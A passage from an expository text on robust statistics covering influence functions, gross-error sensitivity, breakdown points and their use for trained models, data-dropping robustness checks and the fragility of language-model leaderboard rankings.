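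Filzmoser and colleagues show both properties in a small regression simulation. They drew data from a normal distribution, moved one point through a range of positions, and recorded the change in the fitted slope divided by 1/n. They compared least squares, Huber's M-estimator and least trimmed squares, which fits the line after leaving out a fixed percentage of the largest squared residuals. The least squares curve was unbounded, while the other two were bounded. Huber's curve was smooth, but the one for least trimmed squares was jagged because a small move of one point can change which observations the method leaves out.

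The simulation follows one point along one path, and in regression the path matters. For least squares, the influence of an observation (x, y) on the slope is

(x − x̄) r / s_x²,

where r is its residual from the line for the clean data, and x̄ and s_x² are the mean and variance of the inputs. Huber's estimator caps the contribution of r but leaves the factor x − x̄ alone. With instrument settings 1 to 9, x̄ is 5, so a residual of a given size has 21 times as much influence at setting 90 as at setting 9. Filzmoser and colleagues accordingly note that this kind of M-estimator resists only outliers in the response. Hampel had already separated the influence of an observation's position from that of its residual in 1973.

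### Influence and precision

The influence function also determines how precise an estimator is on clean data. Each observation pulls the estimate by about IF(x_i)/n, so for a large sample from G,

T_n ≈ T(G) + (1/n) Σ IF(x_i).

The influence function averages zero over G, so the sum has mean zero and its variance follows from the usual rule for averages. Under some regularity conditions, T_n is approximately normal with variance V/n, where

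V = E_G[IF(x)²].

For the mean, V = E[(x − μ)²] = σ². For the median of normal data, the influence is always ±1.25σ, so V = πσ²/2 = 1.57σ², which gives its efficiency of 64%. An observation a tenth of a standard deviation above the centre has an influence of 0.1σ on the mean and 1.25σ on the median. Although the median's gross-error sensitivity is low, it is imprecise because observations near the centre have so much influence on it.

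Tukey's jackknife, which Huber presents as the sensitivity curve's predecessor, applies a version of this calculation to real samples. It leaves out one observation at a time and computes the pseudovalue nT_n − (n − 1)T_{n−1}, where T_{n−1} is the estimate without that observation. The sample variance of the n pseudovalues, divided by n, estimates the variance of T_n. For the mean, each pseudovalue is the observation itself, and the nine readings give a variance of 0.045/9 = 0.005, or a standard error of 0.07. For the median, the pseudovalues take only two values, 9.6 and 10.0, because they depend only on which side of the middle the omitted reading came from. Huber notes that the jackknife fails for statistics like the median that depend on only a few of the ordered observations.

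### Hampel's optimality problem

A good estimator should have a small V and a small γ*, but at the normal distribution the mean has the smallest possible V and an infinite γ*. Hampel's optimality problem is to find the estimator with the smallest V among those whose γ* is at most a chosen bound K.

Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel’s Problem)* (2015), give a short solution for location M-estimators with a bounded, non-decreasing ψ. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Integration by parts gives E[ψ′(x)] = E[xψ(x)]. Multiplying ψ by a constant does not change the estimator, so we can scale it to make E[xψ(x)] = 1. Then V = E[ψ(x)²], and γ* is the largest value of |ψ|. For any number β,

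E[(ψ(x) − βx)²] = E[ψ(x)²] − 2β + β².

The last two terms do not depend on ψ, so minimising the variance means bringing ψ as close as possible to the line βx while keeping it between −K and K. The best ψ equals βx where βx is within these bounds, and equals the nearer bound elsewhere. This is Huber's estimator with cut-off c = K/β, and the scaling condition requires K = c/(2Φ(c) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

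The straight line is the likelihood score of the normal distribution, the derivative of the log density with respect to its centre. Using the score without truncation gives the mean. Departing from the score reduces precision, so the optimal estimator does so only in the tails, where the bound on influence requires it. For asymmetric models, the truncated score also needs a constant shift to keep the estimator Fisher consistent.

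Since |ψ| ≤ K, E[xψ(x)] is at most K · E|x| = K√(2/π). It has to equal 1, so K must be at least √(π/2), about 1.25. The median attains this bound, so no other estimator in the class has a lower gross-error sensitivity. The formulas give the following values when σ = 1.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | 64% |
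| Huber, c = 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 79% |
| Huber, c = 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 90% |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 95% |
| Huber, c = 2 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 99% |
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 100% |

At both ends of the trade-off between robustness and efficiency, giving up a little of one gains a lot of the other. Raising the gross-error sensitivity from 1.25 to 1.31 increases the efficiency from 64% to 79%. Giving up 1% of the mean's efficiency reduces the sensitivity from infinity to 2.1.

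Minimising the worst-case variance under symmetric contamination, as Huber did in 1964, gives the same estimators. The lecture notes explain the coincidence by showing that, for a non-decreasing ψ, this worst-case variance equals

V/(1 − ε) + εγ*²/(1 − ε)².

Huber's criterion thus includes the gross-error sensitivity as a penalty, while Hampel's constrains it. At ε = 10% the formula gives a variance of 1.94 for the median and 1.50 for Huber's estimator with c = 1.345. The notes call Huber's problem "just a nice mathematical elaboration", which seems harsh, since these variances measure how imprecise each estimator would be under 10% contamination. But the restriction to symmetric contamination is a serious limitation because it excludes bias, and misplaced decimal points may well all shift the estimate in the same direction.

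### Where the derivative misleads

The influence function is a derivative at ε = 0, so it may not accurately describe the effect of larger shares of bad data. Rousseeuw's slides, *Robust Statistics*, illustrate this with an analogy from Galileo, in which a weight's effect is proportional to its size only if the weight is small. For the median of normal data, γ* predicts a worst-case shift of 0.125σ at 10% contamination, slightly less than the actual 0.14σ. At 40%, it predicts 0.50σ, but the actual shift is 0.97σ.

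The prediction can fail even for one observation if it is a leverage point. The misprinted row at setting 90 raised the least squares slope by 1.0. That point lies 86.6 above the clean line, so its influence on the slope is about 1,100, and dividing by nine predicts a rise of 123. This is far too high because the bad point also increases the variance of the inputs, which the formula holds fixed at its clean value. The added variance limits the change in slope to about what the line needs to reach the point. The linear approximation would be accurate only if such points made up much less than a thousandth of the data.

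Outliers that act together cause the opposite error. Suppose the typist shifts the decimal points in the last two rows, so the data include a reading of 102 at setting 80 and 103 at setting 90. An analyst who suspects a mistake might refit the line, leaving out one of these rows at a time.

| Rows left out | Least squares slope |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Setting 80 | 1.08 |
| Setting 90 | 1.21 |
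| Both | 0.08 |

Removing either row alone changes the slope by at most 0.07. If the two changes simply added, removing both rows would give a slope of about 1.15, but it actually gives 0.08. Each bad point keeps the line nearly in place when the other is removed, so neither appears influential on its own. This is the same masking that affected the z-scores, here affecting a measure of influence.

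*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines this problem for analysts who want to know whether dropping a small fraction of their data could overturn a conclusion. Trying every subset is usually impossible, so they approximate. The additive method sums the effects of single observations, and the greedy method repeatedly removes the most influential observation and refits. The greedy method would find both bad rows here, since the second becomes conspicuous once the first is gone, but the paper identifies cases where both methods fail. It also describes a two-step remedy that Atkinson proposed in 1986, which uses a highly robust fit to find suspicious groups and then single-point measures to confirm them.

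Groups of unusual observations also occur in data without typing errors. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, plots the temperature and light intensity of 47 stars in a cluster, of which 43 follow one pattern and four are giants. The four giants noticeably shift the mean and distort the ellipse that summarises the covariance. Removing any one giant would still leave three in the same corner of the plot.

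Two estimators can share an influence function but respond quite differently to a group of outliers. For normal data, a mean that trims a ninth of the observations at each end has the same influence function as Huber's estimator with c = 1.22, and so the same efficiency and gross-error sensitivity. But with two misprints in the nine readings, the trimmed mean is 23.1, while Huber's estimator, with residuals measured in units of the scaled median absolute deviation, is 10.02. In Rousseeuw's comparison of their breakdown points, Huber's estimator tolerates almost 50% bad data, while a trimmed mean tolerates only the share it trims at each end.

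An estimator can have an infinite gross-error sensitivity γ* and still resist small amounts of contamination. Yohai and Zamar, in *Unbounded Influence M-Estimates of Regression*, prove that γ* is infinite for many robust regression methods, including least trimmed squares. The curve in the simulation by Filzmoser and colleagues can still be bounded, because the harmful points lie far out in x but close enough to the line to escape trimming. The worst-case bias of these methods grows like √ε for a small contamination fraction ε. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, which makes γ* infinite, but the bias still goes to zero as ε does. For least squares, the worst-case bias is infinite at every positive ε. Because γ* is infinite in both cases, Yohai and Zamar propose a generalised sensitivity that distinguishes them.

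## Influence functions for trained models

An M-estimator of location and a neural network both minimise a sum of losses, so Hampel's derivative takes nearly the same form for each, even though the estimator has one parameter and the network may have billions. People who train models usually want this derivative to find out which training examples a prediction depends on, and whether the prediction would change without them. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show this, but 50,000 examples would require 50,000 training runs.

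### Up-weighting one example

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i), where each z_i is a training example, an input together with its correct output. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the new parameters θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εℓ(θ, z). The gradient is zero at a minimum:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇ℓ(θ_ε, z) = 0.

Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term becomes H times the derivative of θ_ε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second becomes ∇ℓ(θ̂, z). Solving gives

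dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z).

Hampel's definition also multiplies the weight of the other data by 1 − ε, which makes no difference here because their average gradient at θ̂ is zero. For a location M-estimator, the gradient is −ψ and the Hessian is E[ψ′], which gives the formula in the previous section. Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so it changes the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z)/n.

The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss at a test point:

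dℓ(θ_ε, z_test)/dε = −∇ℓ(θ̂, z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z).

A negative value means that extra weight on z lowers the test loss, so z is a helpful example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied these formulas to image classifiers and other learned models. Koh and Liang point out that examples the model fits badly have large gradients and therefore more influence. The inverse Hessian increases the influence of an example that moves the parameters in a direction where the loss on the other examples rises slowly.

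### A check by hand

The nine readings make a case small enough to work through. Subtract 5 from each instrument setting to get x and 10 from each reading to get y, and fit the line y = θx with loss ½(y − θx)². The sum of xy is 4.5 and the sum of x² is 60, so the slope is 0.075, as before. An example with residual r has gradient −xr, and the Hessian is 60/9. Removing the example should therefore change the slope by about

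−xr / Σx².

Refitting without it gives the exact change, which is −xr / (Σx² − x²).

The table compares the two for one good row and for two versions of the misprint.

| Row removed | Slope with the row | Predicted slope without it | Actual slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1, reading 9.6 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| Setting 9, reading misprinted as 103 | 6.26 | 1.72 | 0.075 |
| Setting 90, reading 103 (both misprinted) | 1.088 | 1.082 | 0.075 |

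The approximation holds the Hessian fixed, although removing a row also removes that row's contribution to it. At setting 9 the contribution is 16/60, or 27%, so the formula gives 73% of the true change, however large the misprint. At setting 90 the bad row contributes 99.4% of the Hessian, so the formula gives 0.6% of the change. In the previous section the influence function overstated this row's effect by a factor of more than 100 because we evaluated it at the clean line. Someone who has only the contaminated data has to evaluate it at the distorted line, where the row appears to have little effect.

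The loss at a test point behaves similarly. Suppose a reading at setting 10 is 10.6, so x = 5 and y = 0.6. The loss there is 0.0253. According to the formula, removing the first row would raise it to 0.0328, while refitting without that row raises it to 0.0366.

In a training set of thousands, one example usually contributes a tiny share of the Hessian, so the error is small, but a group of examples can contribute a lot. For this reason, Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add second-order terms, and find that on linear models these bring the estimates closer to the true effects. For the first row of the table, the next term of the expansion improves the predicted slope from 0.0683 to 0.0666, against a true value of 0.0659. For the row at setting 90, the predicted change is more than 100 times too small, and the next term only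 doubles it.

### Kernel methods

The derivation assumed that the loss has second derivatives, that the minimum is unique and that the Hessian has an inverse. Kernel regression is a flexible method that can meet all three conditions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the fitted function f is a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The method chooses f to minimise

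(1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for more irregular functions and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If L is convex in the prediction, the penalty guarantees a unique minimum.

Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, proved that the influence function exists when the kernel is bounded and continuous and the loss is convex and twice differentiable, under mild conditions on the tails of the data. Only one part of it depends on the contaminating point (x, y):

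−L′(y, f(x)) S⁻¹Φ(x).

Here L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, S is the Hessian of the penalised loss, and Φ(x) is the similarity function centred at x. The formula has the same form as −H⁻¹∇ℓ, with a function in place of a list of parameters.

With a Gaussian kernel, Φ(x) has norm 1 for every x, so a remote input cannot inflate the expression. The influence function is therefore bounded if and only if L′ is. This means a loss that depends only on the residual must grow no faster than linearly. The logistic loss meets this condition because it is nearly linear for large residuals, but the squared loss does not.

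This theorem does not apply to Huber's loss, which has no second derivative at its cut-off, or to the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression, which ignores residuals below a threshold and grows linearly above it. Christmann and Steinwart cover both losses with another theorem. If the slope of the loss never exceeds M and k(x, x) never exceeds 1, the norm of the sensitivity curve is at most 2M/λ for any data set and any added point.

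In one of their simulations, Christmann and Steinwart fitted 101 points with a Gaussian kernel, an ε-insensitive loss of slope 1 and λ = 0.05. By that bound, replacing one point with any other can change the prediction at any input by at most 2/(0.05 × 101), or about 0.40. When they moved one response to 100, far above the rest, the fit changed much less than a least squares fit with the same kernel did.

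But this protection comes from the penalty and disappears as λ shrinks. In another simulation they added two points at x = 100, with responses of 0 and 100, to data whose inputs ran from −5 to 5. One fit used λ = 0.00005, which makes the same bound about 390, so large that it rules out almost nothing. They conclude that one cannot expect robust predictions in a region with hardly any training data, because a single new point there may determine the fit. The kernel does confine the damage, since up to three bad points at x = 100 strongly affected a straight-line fit but left the Gaussian fit stable.

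Another weakness is that the method minimises an average loss, and an average is not robust. If the contaminating distribution has heavy enough tails, the average loss is infinite for every candidate function at any positive ε. Christmann and Steinwart suggest minimising the median loss instead, which they expect to be more robust but harder to compute. Classification is easier in this respect, since a label can only be 1 or −1. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) had already given conditions for bounded influence in classification, with support vector machines and kernel logistic regression as special cases.

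All of this concerns a few bad points among good ones. Rounding, or an instrument that drifts, moves every point a little. Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024), in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, prove a version of Hampel's qualitative robustness for this case. It holds for convex losses in large enough samples, provided that the candidate functions have bounded norm and the data have bounded moments. For smoother losses, and under a further regularity condition on the solution, they also bound the change in the fitted function when each z_i becomes z_i′:

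‖f − f′‖ ≤ (C/n) Σ max(1, ‖z_i‖, ‖z_i′‖)^(p−1) ‖z_i − z_i′‖.

Their assumptions require p to be at least 3, so the bound is far more useful for small errors than for gross ones. If z is the reading alone and p = 3, a rounding error of 0.05 in a reading of 10.3 adds about 5 to the sum, while mistyping the reading as 103 adds about 980,000. Zhang and colleagues mainly assume that all the perturbed data come independently from one distribution, and they accept that this may fail when a small share of the data is seriously corrupted. For that case they return to the influence function and extend it to problems with constraints on f.

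### Stability and privacy

Learning theorists study the effect of a single training example under the name algorithmic stability. A training method is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example, from any training set, changes the loss at any point by at most β. For kernel regression with a loss of bounded slope, Christmann and Steinwart's theorem gives a β proportional to 1/(λn). A stable method cannot fit its training examples much better than new ones, because swapping a training example for a new one hardly changes the model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that stability is necessary and sufficient for learnability, which roughly means that the method's results approach the best possible as data accumulate. The influence function is a local counterpart of β, since it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change at one particular distribution.

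Differential privacy also limits the effect of one record, so that nobody can tell from a published result whether a given person's data went into it. It requires a randomised method whose probability of producing any given set of outputs changes by at most a fixed factor when one record changes. A common method adds noise in proportion to the largest change that one record could cause in any data set. Suppose we clip all readings to between 9 and 11. Replacing one of nine readings can then move the mean by at most 2/9, or 0.22. For the nine clean readings, it can move the median by at most 0.1. But if five readings were 9 and four were 11, changing one 9 to 11 would move the median by 2. The median therefore needs nine times as much noise as the clipped mean, although it resists gross errors far better than the unclipped mean. Dwork and Lei's *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*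 (2009) avoids adding noise for such worst cases by first using a differentially private test to check whether the estimate is stable for the actual data set.

### Deep networks

For a network with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, so a million parameters give a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming the full matrix. They compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z_test) once for each test point, and the influence of every training example is then −s·∇ℓ(θ̂, z). To find s, they use iterative methods that need only products of the Hessian with a vector. One such product for a single example takes about as much computation as a gradient.

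They checked the estimates against retraining on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For logistic regression with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They repeated the comparison with the 100 most influential images for a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes.

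That is a good result, but the network was tiny and the test was lenient. After removing an image, Koh and Liang trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, so the new network was likely to end up near the old one. Each assumption behind the formula fails for real networks.

**The optimum is not unique.** Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. Random choices in training can also change the predictions more than any one example does. When this happens, the difference between a single retrained network and the original is mostly due to chance.

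**The Hessian may have no inverse.** If we write the slope of the earlier regression as a product, θ = ab, like a network with two layers of one weight each, then doubling a and halving b changes nothing, so the loss is flat in one direction and the Hessian is singular. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H by H + λI for a small λ. With a = b = √0.075, which keeps the slope at 0.075, damping multiplies the estimated influence on the slope by 1/(1 + λ). The estimate is 1% too small with λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their network, and would be half the correct value with λ = 1. Light damping is harmless in this example, but a network has many directions that are nearly but not exactly flat, and there the choice of λ affects the answer. Damping also deals with negative curvature, which occurs when training stops at a point that isn't a minimum.

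**Training stops early.** The derivation assumed that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. If the gradient is not zero, further training changes the parameters even when no training data is removed. Koh and Liang's network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They handle this by fitting a quadratic approximation to the loss around the point where training stopped.

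Losses with kinks cause a problem that is easier to fix. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, whose loss is piecewise linear, and found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they used a smooth approximation to the loss in the influence calculation only, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects found by retraining.

Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) later found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often poor for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the test point and whether training had included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

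*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) examines why influence estimates differ from the effect of retraining without an example. It separates the discrepancy into several parts, including the effects of starting from trained parameters, of damping and of incomplete training. It finds that the estimates closely approximate the effect of adjusting the trained network to fit one example slightly worse, while penalising any change in its weights or its other predictions. The estimates can still show which examples support a prediction. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if an example had never been in the training set, because a network trained from scratch might have learned the same thing from other examples.

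Grosse and colleagues used this reinterpretation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with smaller blocks that a computer can invert. Retraining models of that size to check individual estimates was infeasible, so they tested the approximation on much smaller networks by comparing its estimates with the quantity that Bae and colleagues had identified. In the larger language models, the most influential training texts tended to share an idea with the model's output, not just its wording. But the influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order.

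*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids assuming an optimum by differentiating through the training run itself, step by step, with respect to the weight of each example. The derivative then describes the parameters that training actually produced, and predictions based on it of the effect of removing data came close to the best achievable. This requires much more computation than a single solve at the end of training.

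Rough influence estimates can still help people find the training examples behind a model's errors. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after deliberately removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, so the model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when they computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) similarly traces the predictions of text models back to training examples. An attacker can use the same derivatives to find a change to a training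 image that makes the model misclassify a chosen test image.

### Dropping a little data

Readers of a study often care less about individual observations than about whether a handful of them decided the result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used influence functions to test for this. They look for the set of at most a fraction α of the data whose removal changes a conclusion the most. With 400 observations, there are about a billion sets of four, and checking them all at one second each would take over 33 years. They instead estimate the effect of removing a set by adding up the effects of removing each observation on its own, like the additive method in the previous section.

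Their method gives each observation a weight of 1 and computes the derivative of the result with respect to each weight. These derivatives are the values of the influence function at the observed data, divided by N. The analyst sorts them to find which observations to drop for the largest change in a chosen direction, and adds up the derivatives for those observations to predict the size of the change. The analyst then drops the observations and refits. If the conclusion changes, the refit proves that dropping them is enough to change it, even if the approximation used to find them was crude. If the conclusion does not change, dropping a different set might still change it.

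Seven trials of microcredit compared households with and without better access to small loans. The largest, in Mexico, covered 16,561 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Broderick and colleagues obtained the following results by refitting the model.

| Households dropped | Estimated effect | Standard error |
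|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 14, chosen to lower the estimate | −10.96 | 5.57 |
| 15, chosen to raise the estimate | 7.03 | 2.55 |

The last two estimates are both statistically significant, so dropping fewer than 0.1% of the households can produce a significant loss or a significant gain. The original estimate was not significant, so its sign was already weak evidence of the effect's direction. Removing the most influential household cut the estimated variance by about 70%, which makes that household a gross outlier.

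Other cases are harder to explain by outliers or a lack of significance. In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01, but dropping around 0.5% of the sample reversed the sign of most of them. For one outcome, dropping 11 of about 22,000 people removed significance. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the effects on the recipients' better-off neighbours lost significance when three households were dropped, although the original analysis had already excluded households with very high consumption. The effects on the poor households were much more robust. In the last of the three periods studied, reversing the sign required dropping 6.6% of the data.

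This can happen without any bad observations, as with the mean of normal data. Dropping the highest 1% lowers the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. The standard error is one standard deviation divided by √N, so it shrinks as N grows. Dropping that 1% would therefore change the sign of a mean 2.6 standard errors above zero with 10,000 observations, or 26 standard errors above zero with a million. Broderick and colleagues find that the deciding quantity is a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the change needed to overturn the conclusion divided by the product of √N and the standard error. A larger sample can make a small effect statistically significant without increasing this ratio.

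A result can fail this test and still correctly describe the population sampled, because the test drops the observations whose removal damages the result most. They are identified from the data, and a random process would be unlikely to remove exactly those. Failure matters more to someone who wants to apply the finding to another population, whose makeup may differ slightly. Broderick and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep such results but treat them as less general.

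The approximation has failed in some real analyses, including a more complex model of the microcredit data, where it performed badly for a variance parameter. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* relates this failure to the constraint that a variance cannot be negative, which a linear approximation ignores.

### Rankings of language models

The same test applies to public leaderboards that rank language models by human preference. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

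1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Here θ_i is the score of model i. Fitting the scores is a form of logistic regression, so the influence of each vote has a simple formula. Unexpected results have the most influence. If one model is expected to beat another 90% of the time, a win has a residual of 0.1 and a loss has a residual of −0.9, so a loss has nine times as much influence on the scores.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues used influence functions to look for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They confirmed every change by refitting the scores.

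| Data set | Judge | Votes or matches dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

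On Chatbot Arena, two votes decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 came first. In each vote, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. In a separate search, Huang and colleagues found three votes whose removal swapped the models in fifth and sixth place. These models are long out of date, but the result concerns the ranking method and would apply to any pair with nearly equal scores.

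Such near-ties probably explain much of the fragility. Huang and colleagues find that a ranking is easier to overturn when the two scores are close, and two versions of the same model might well be equally good. In that case the votes can't show which is better, and the mistake is to publish a ranking at all. Basketball ratings are about as fragile as those from human-judged arenas, even though the results of basketball games depend little on opinion.

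MT-bench is more robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gap between its top two may be wider. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. Neither rankings from human judges nor rankings from language-model judges were consistently more robust.

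Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings based on confidence intervals, which allow models to share a place. These should help with near-ties, but in some arenas, a model that held first place alone still lost that position after Huang and colleagues dropped a small fraction of the votes.

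## The breakdown point: how much bad data an estimator survives

Dropping a few votes or households can only move an estimate to a value the remaining data support. Misprints, faulty instruments and poisoning attacks replace good values with bad ones, which can do far more damage. The influence function describes this damage when the share of bad data is tiny. The breakdown point is the share at which the damage becomes unlimited.

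### The maximum-bias curve

For a contamination fraction ε, the maximum bias is the largest error that any contaminating distribution H can cause:

B(ε) = sup_H |T((1 − ε)G + εH) − T(G)|.

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, relate this curve to the other measures of robustness. Its slope at ε = 0 measures sensitivity to small amounts of contamination. For the median, this slope is the gross-error sensitivity γ*. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which B(ε) is infinite. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because its B(ε) is infinite at every positive ε. For the median of normal data with standard deviation σ, the worst-case shift derived earlier gives these values.

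| Contamination fraction ε | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 49% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bias of the median, in units of σ | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 2.06 | 2.88 |

The curve reaches infinity at 50%, but it climbs slowly. This is because the median stays within the range of the good data as long as they are the majority, and normal data contain few extreme values. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves a similar result for samples. If k of n values are bad, with k between n/5 and n/2, the median's error is very likely to be at most a constant times σ√log(en/(n − 2k)).

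Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest possible maximum bias among location estimators that shift with the data. Adrover and Ruiz remark that statisticians usually neglect the maximum-bias curve because it is hard to derive for most estimators.

In the contamination model, an adversary adds bad data but cannot choose which good data is lost. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) also considers a harsher model, in which the adversary can move values from one side of the data to the other. Under this model, corrupting 10% of the data can shift the median of normal data by 0.25σ instead of 0.14σ, though the median's breakdown point is still 50%.

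### Replacing some of the nine readings

For a sample x of n observations, the finite-sample breakdown point is

min { m/n : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where x′ is any data set obtained by replacing m of the observations. David Donoho and Huber introduced this version in the early 1980s.

One bad reading can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/9. The mean of the middle seven survives one bad reading but not two on the same side, so its breakdown point is 2/9. In general, a mean that discards g values at each end has a breakdown point of (g + 1)/n. The median is the fifth of the nine sorted values. It stays within the range of the good readings unless at least five are bad, so its breakdown point is 5/9.

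Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that M-estimators of location with a symmetric loss and a bounded, non-decreasing ψ also have a breakdown point of one half. If each observation pulls the estimate with a force of at most K, m bad observations pull with a force of at most mK. Once the estimate is far from the n − m good observations, they pull it back with a force of (n − m)K, which is greater than mK as long as the good observations are the majority.

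The next table gives the largest shift that replacing m readings can cause. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) calls this the m-sensitivity and treats it as a maximum-bias curve for a single data set. For these estimators, it is the larger of the shifts caused by replacing the m lowest readings with enormous positive values and by replacing the m highest with enormous negative ones. Huber's estimator here has a fixed cut-off of 0.2. If the analyst estimates the cut-off from the same data, the bad readings change it too, and Ke and Avella Medina can give only upper and lower bounds on the m-sensitivity.

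| Readings replaced | Mean | Middle seven | Middle five | Huber | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 5 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

An estimator with a breakdown point of 2/9 can fail even when only 10% of readings are bad on average. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of being bad, a batch of nine contains two or more bad readings, enough to break this estimator, 23% of the time. It contains five or more, the number needed to break the median, only 0.09% of the time.

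### Scale estimates can shrink to zero

An estimate of scale breaks down if bad data can make it zero or arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather (2005, *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"*) count zero as breakdown because analysts often divide by the scale. If the median absolute deviation is zero, for example, an outlier rule based on it flags every reading that differs from the median. A suitable measure of the difference between two scale estimates, s₁ and s₂, is therefore |log(s₁/s₂)|, which is infinite when either estimate is zero or infinite.

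For the nine readings, it takes five bad values to make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large, but only three to make it zero. Two readings are already 10.0, so if three others become 10.0, more than half of the readings equal the median. The breakdown point is therefore 3/9.

*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a sample of eleven values in which five equal 1.3. Changing a sixth value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes the median absolute deviation zero, so its breakdown point is 1/11 for this sample. If all eleven values were different, it would be 5/11. Coarse rounding creates such ties, so an instrument with too few digits can make a supposedly robust measure of spread very fragile, even to bad values that don't look like outliers.

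### Why one half is the limit for location

A location estimator is translation equivariant if adding c to every observation adds c to the estimate. The mean and the median both have this property, so converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin raises each of them by 273.15. No translation equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above 5/9 for nine readings, or above about one half in general.

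To prove this, take the nine readings and add c to five of them. Call the result sample A. Now subtract c from all nine values in A to get sample B. The five readings that had moved are back where they started, and the other four are now c too low. Sample A differs from the original in five places and sample B in four. Since B is A shifted by −c, equivariance gives

T(A) − T(B) = c.

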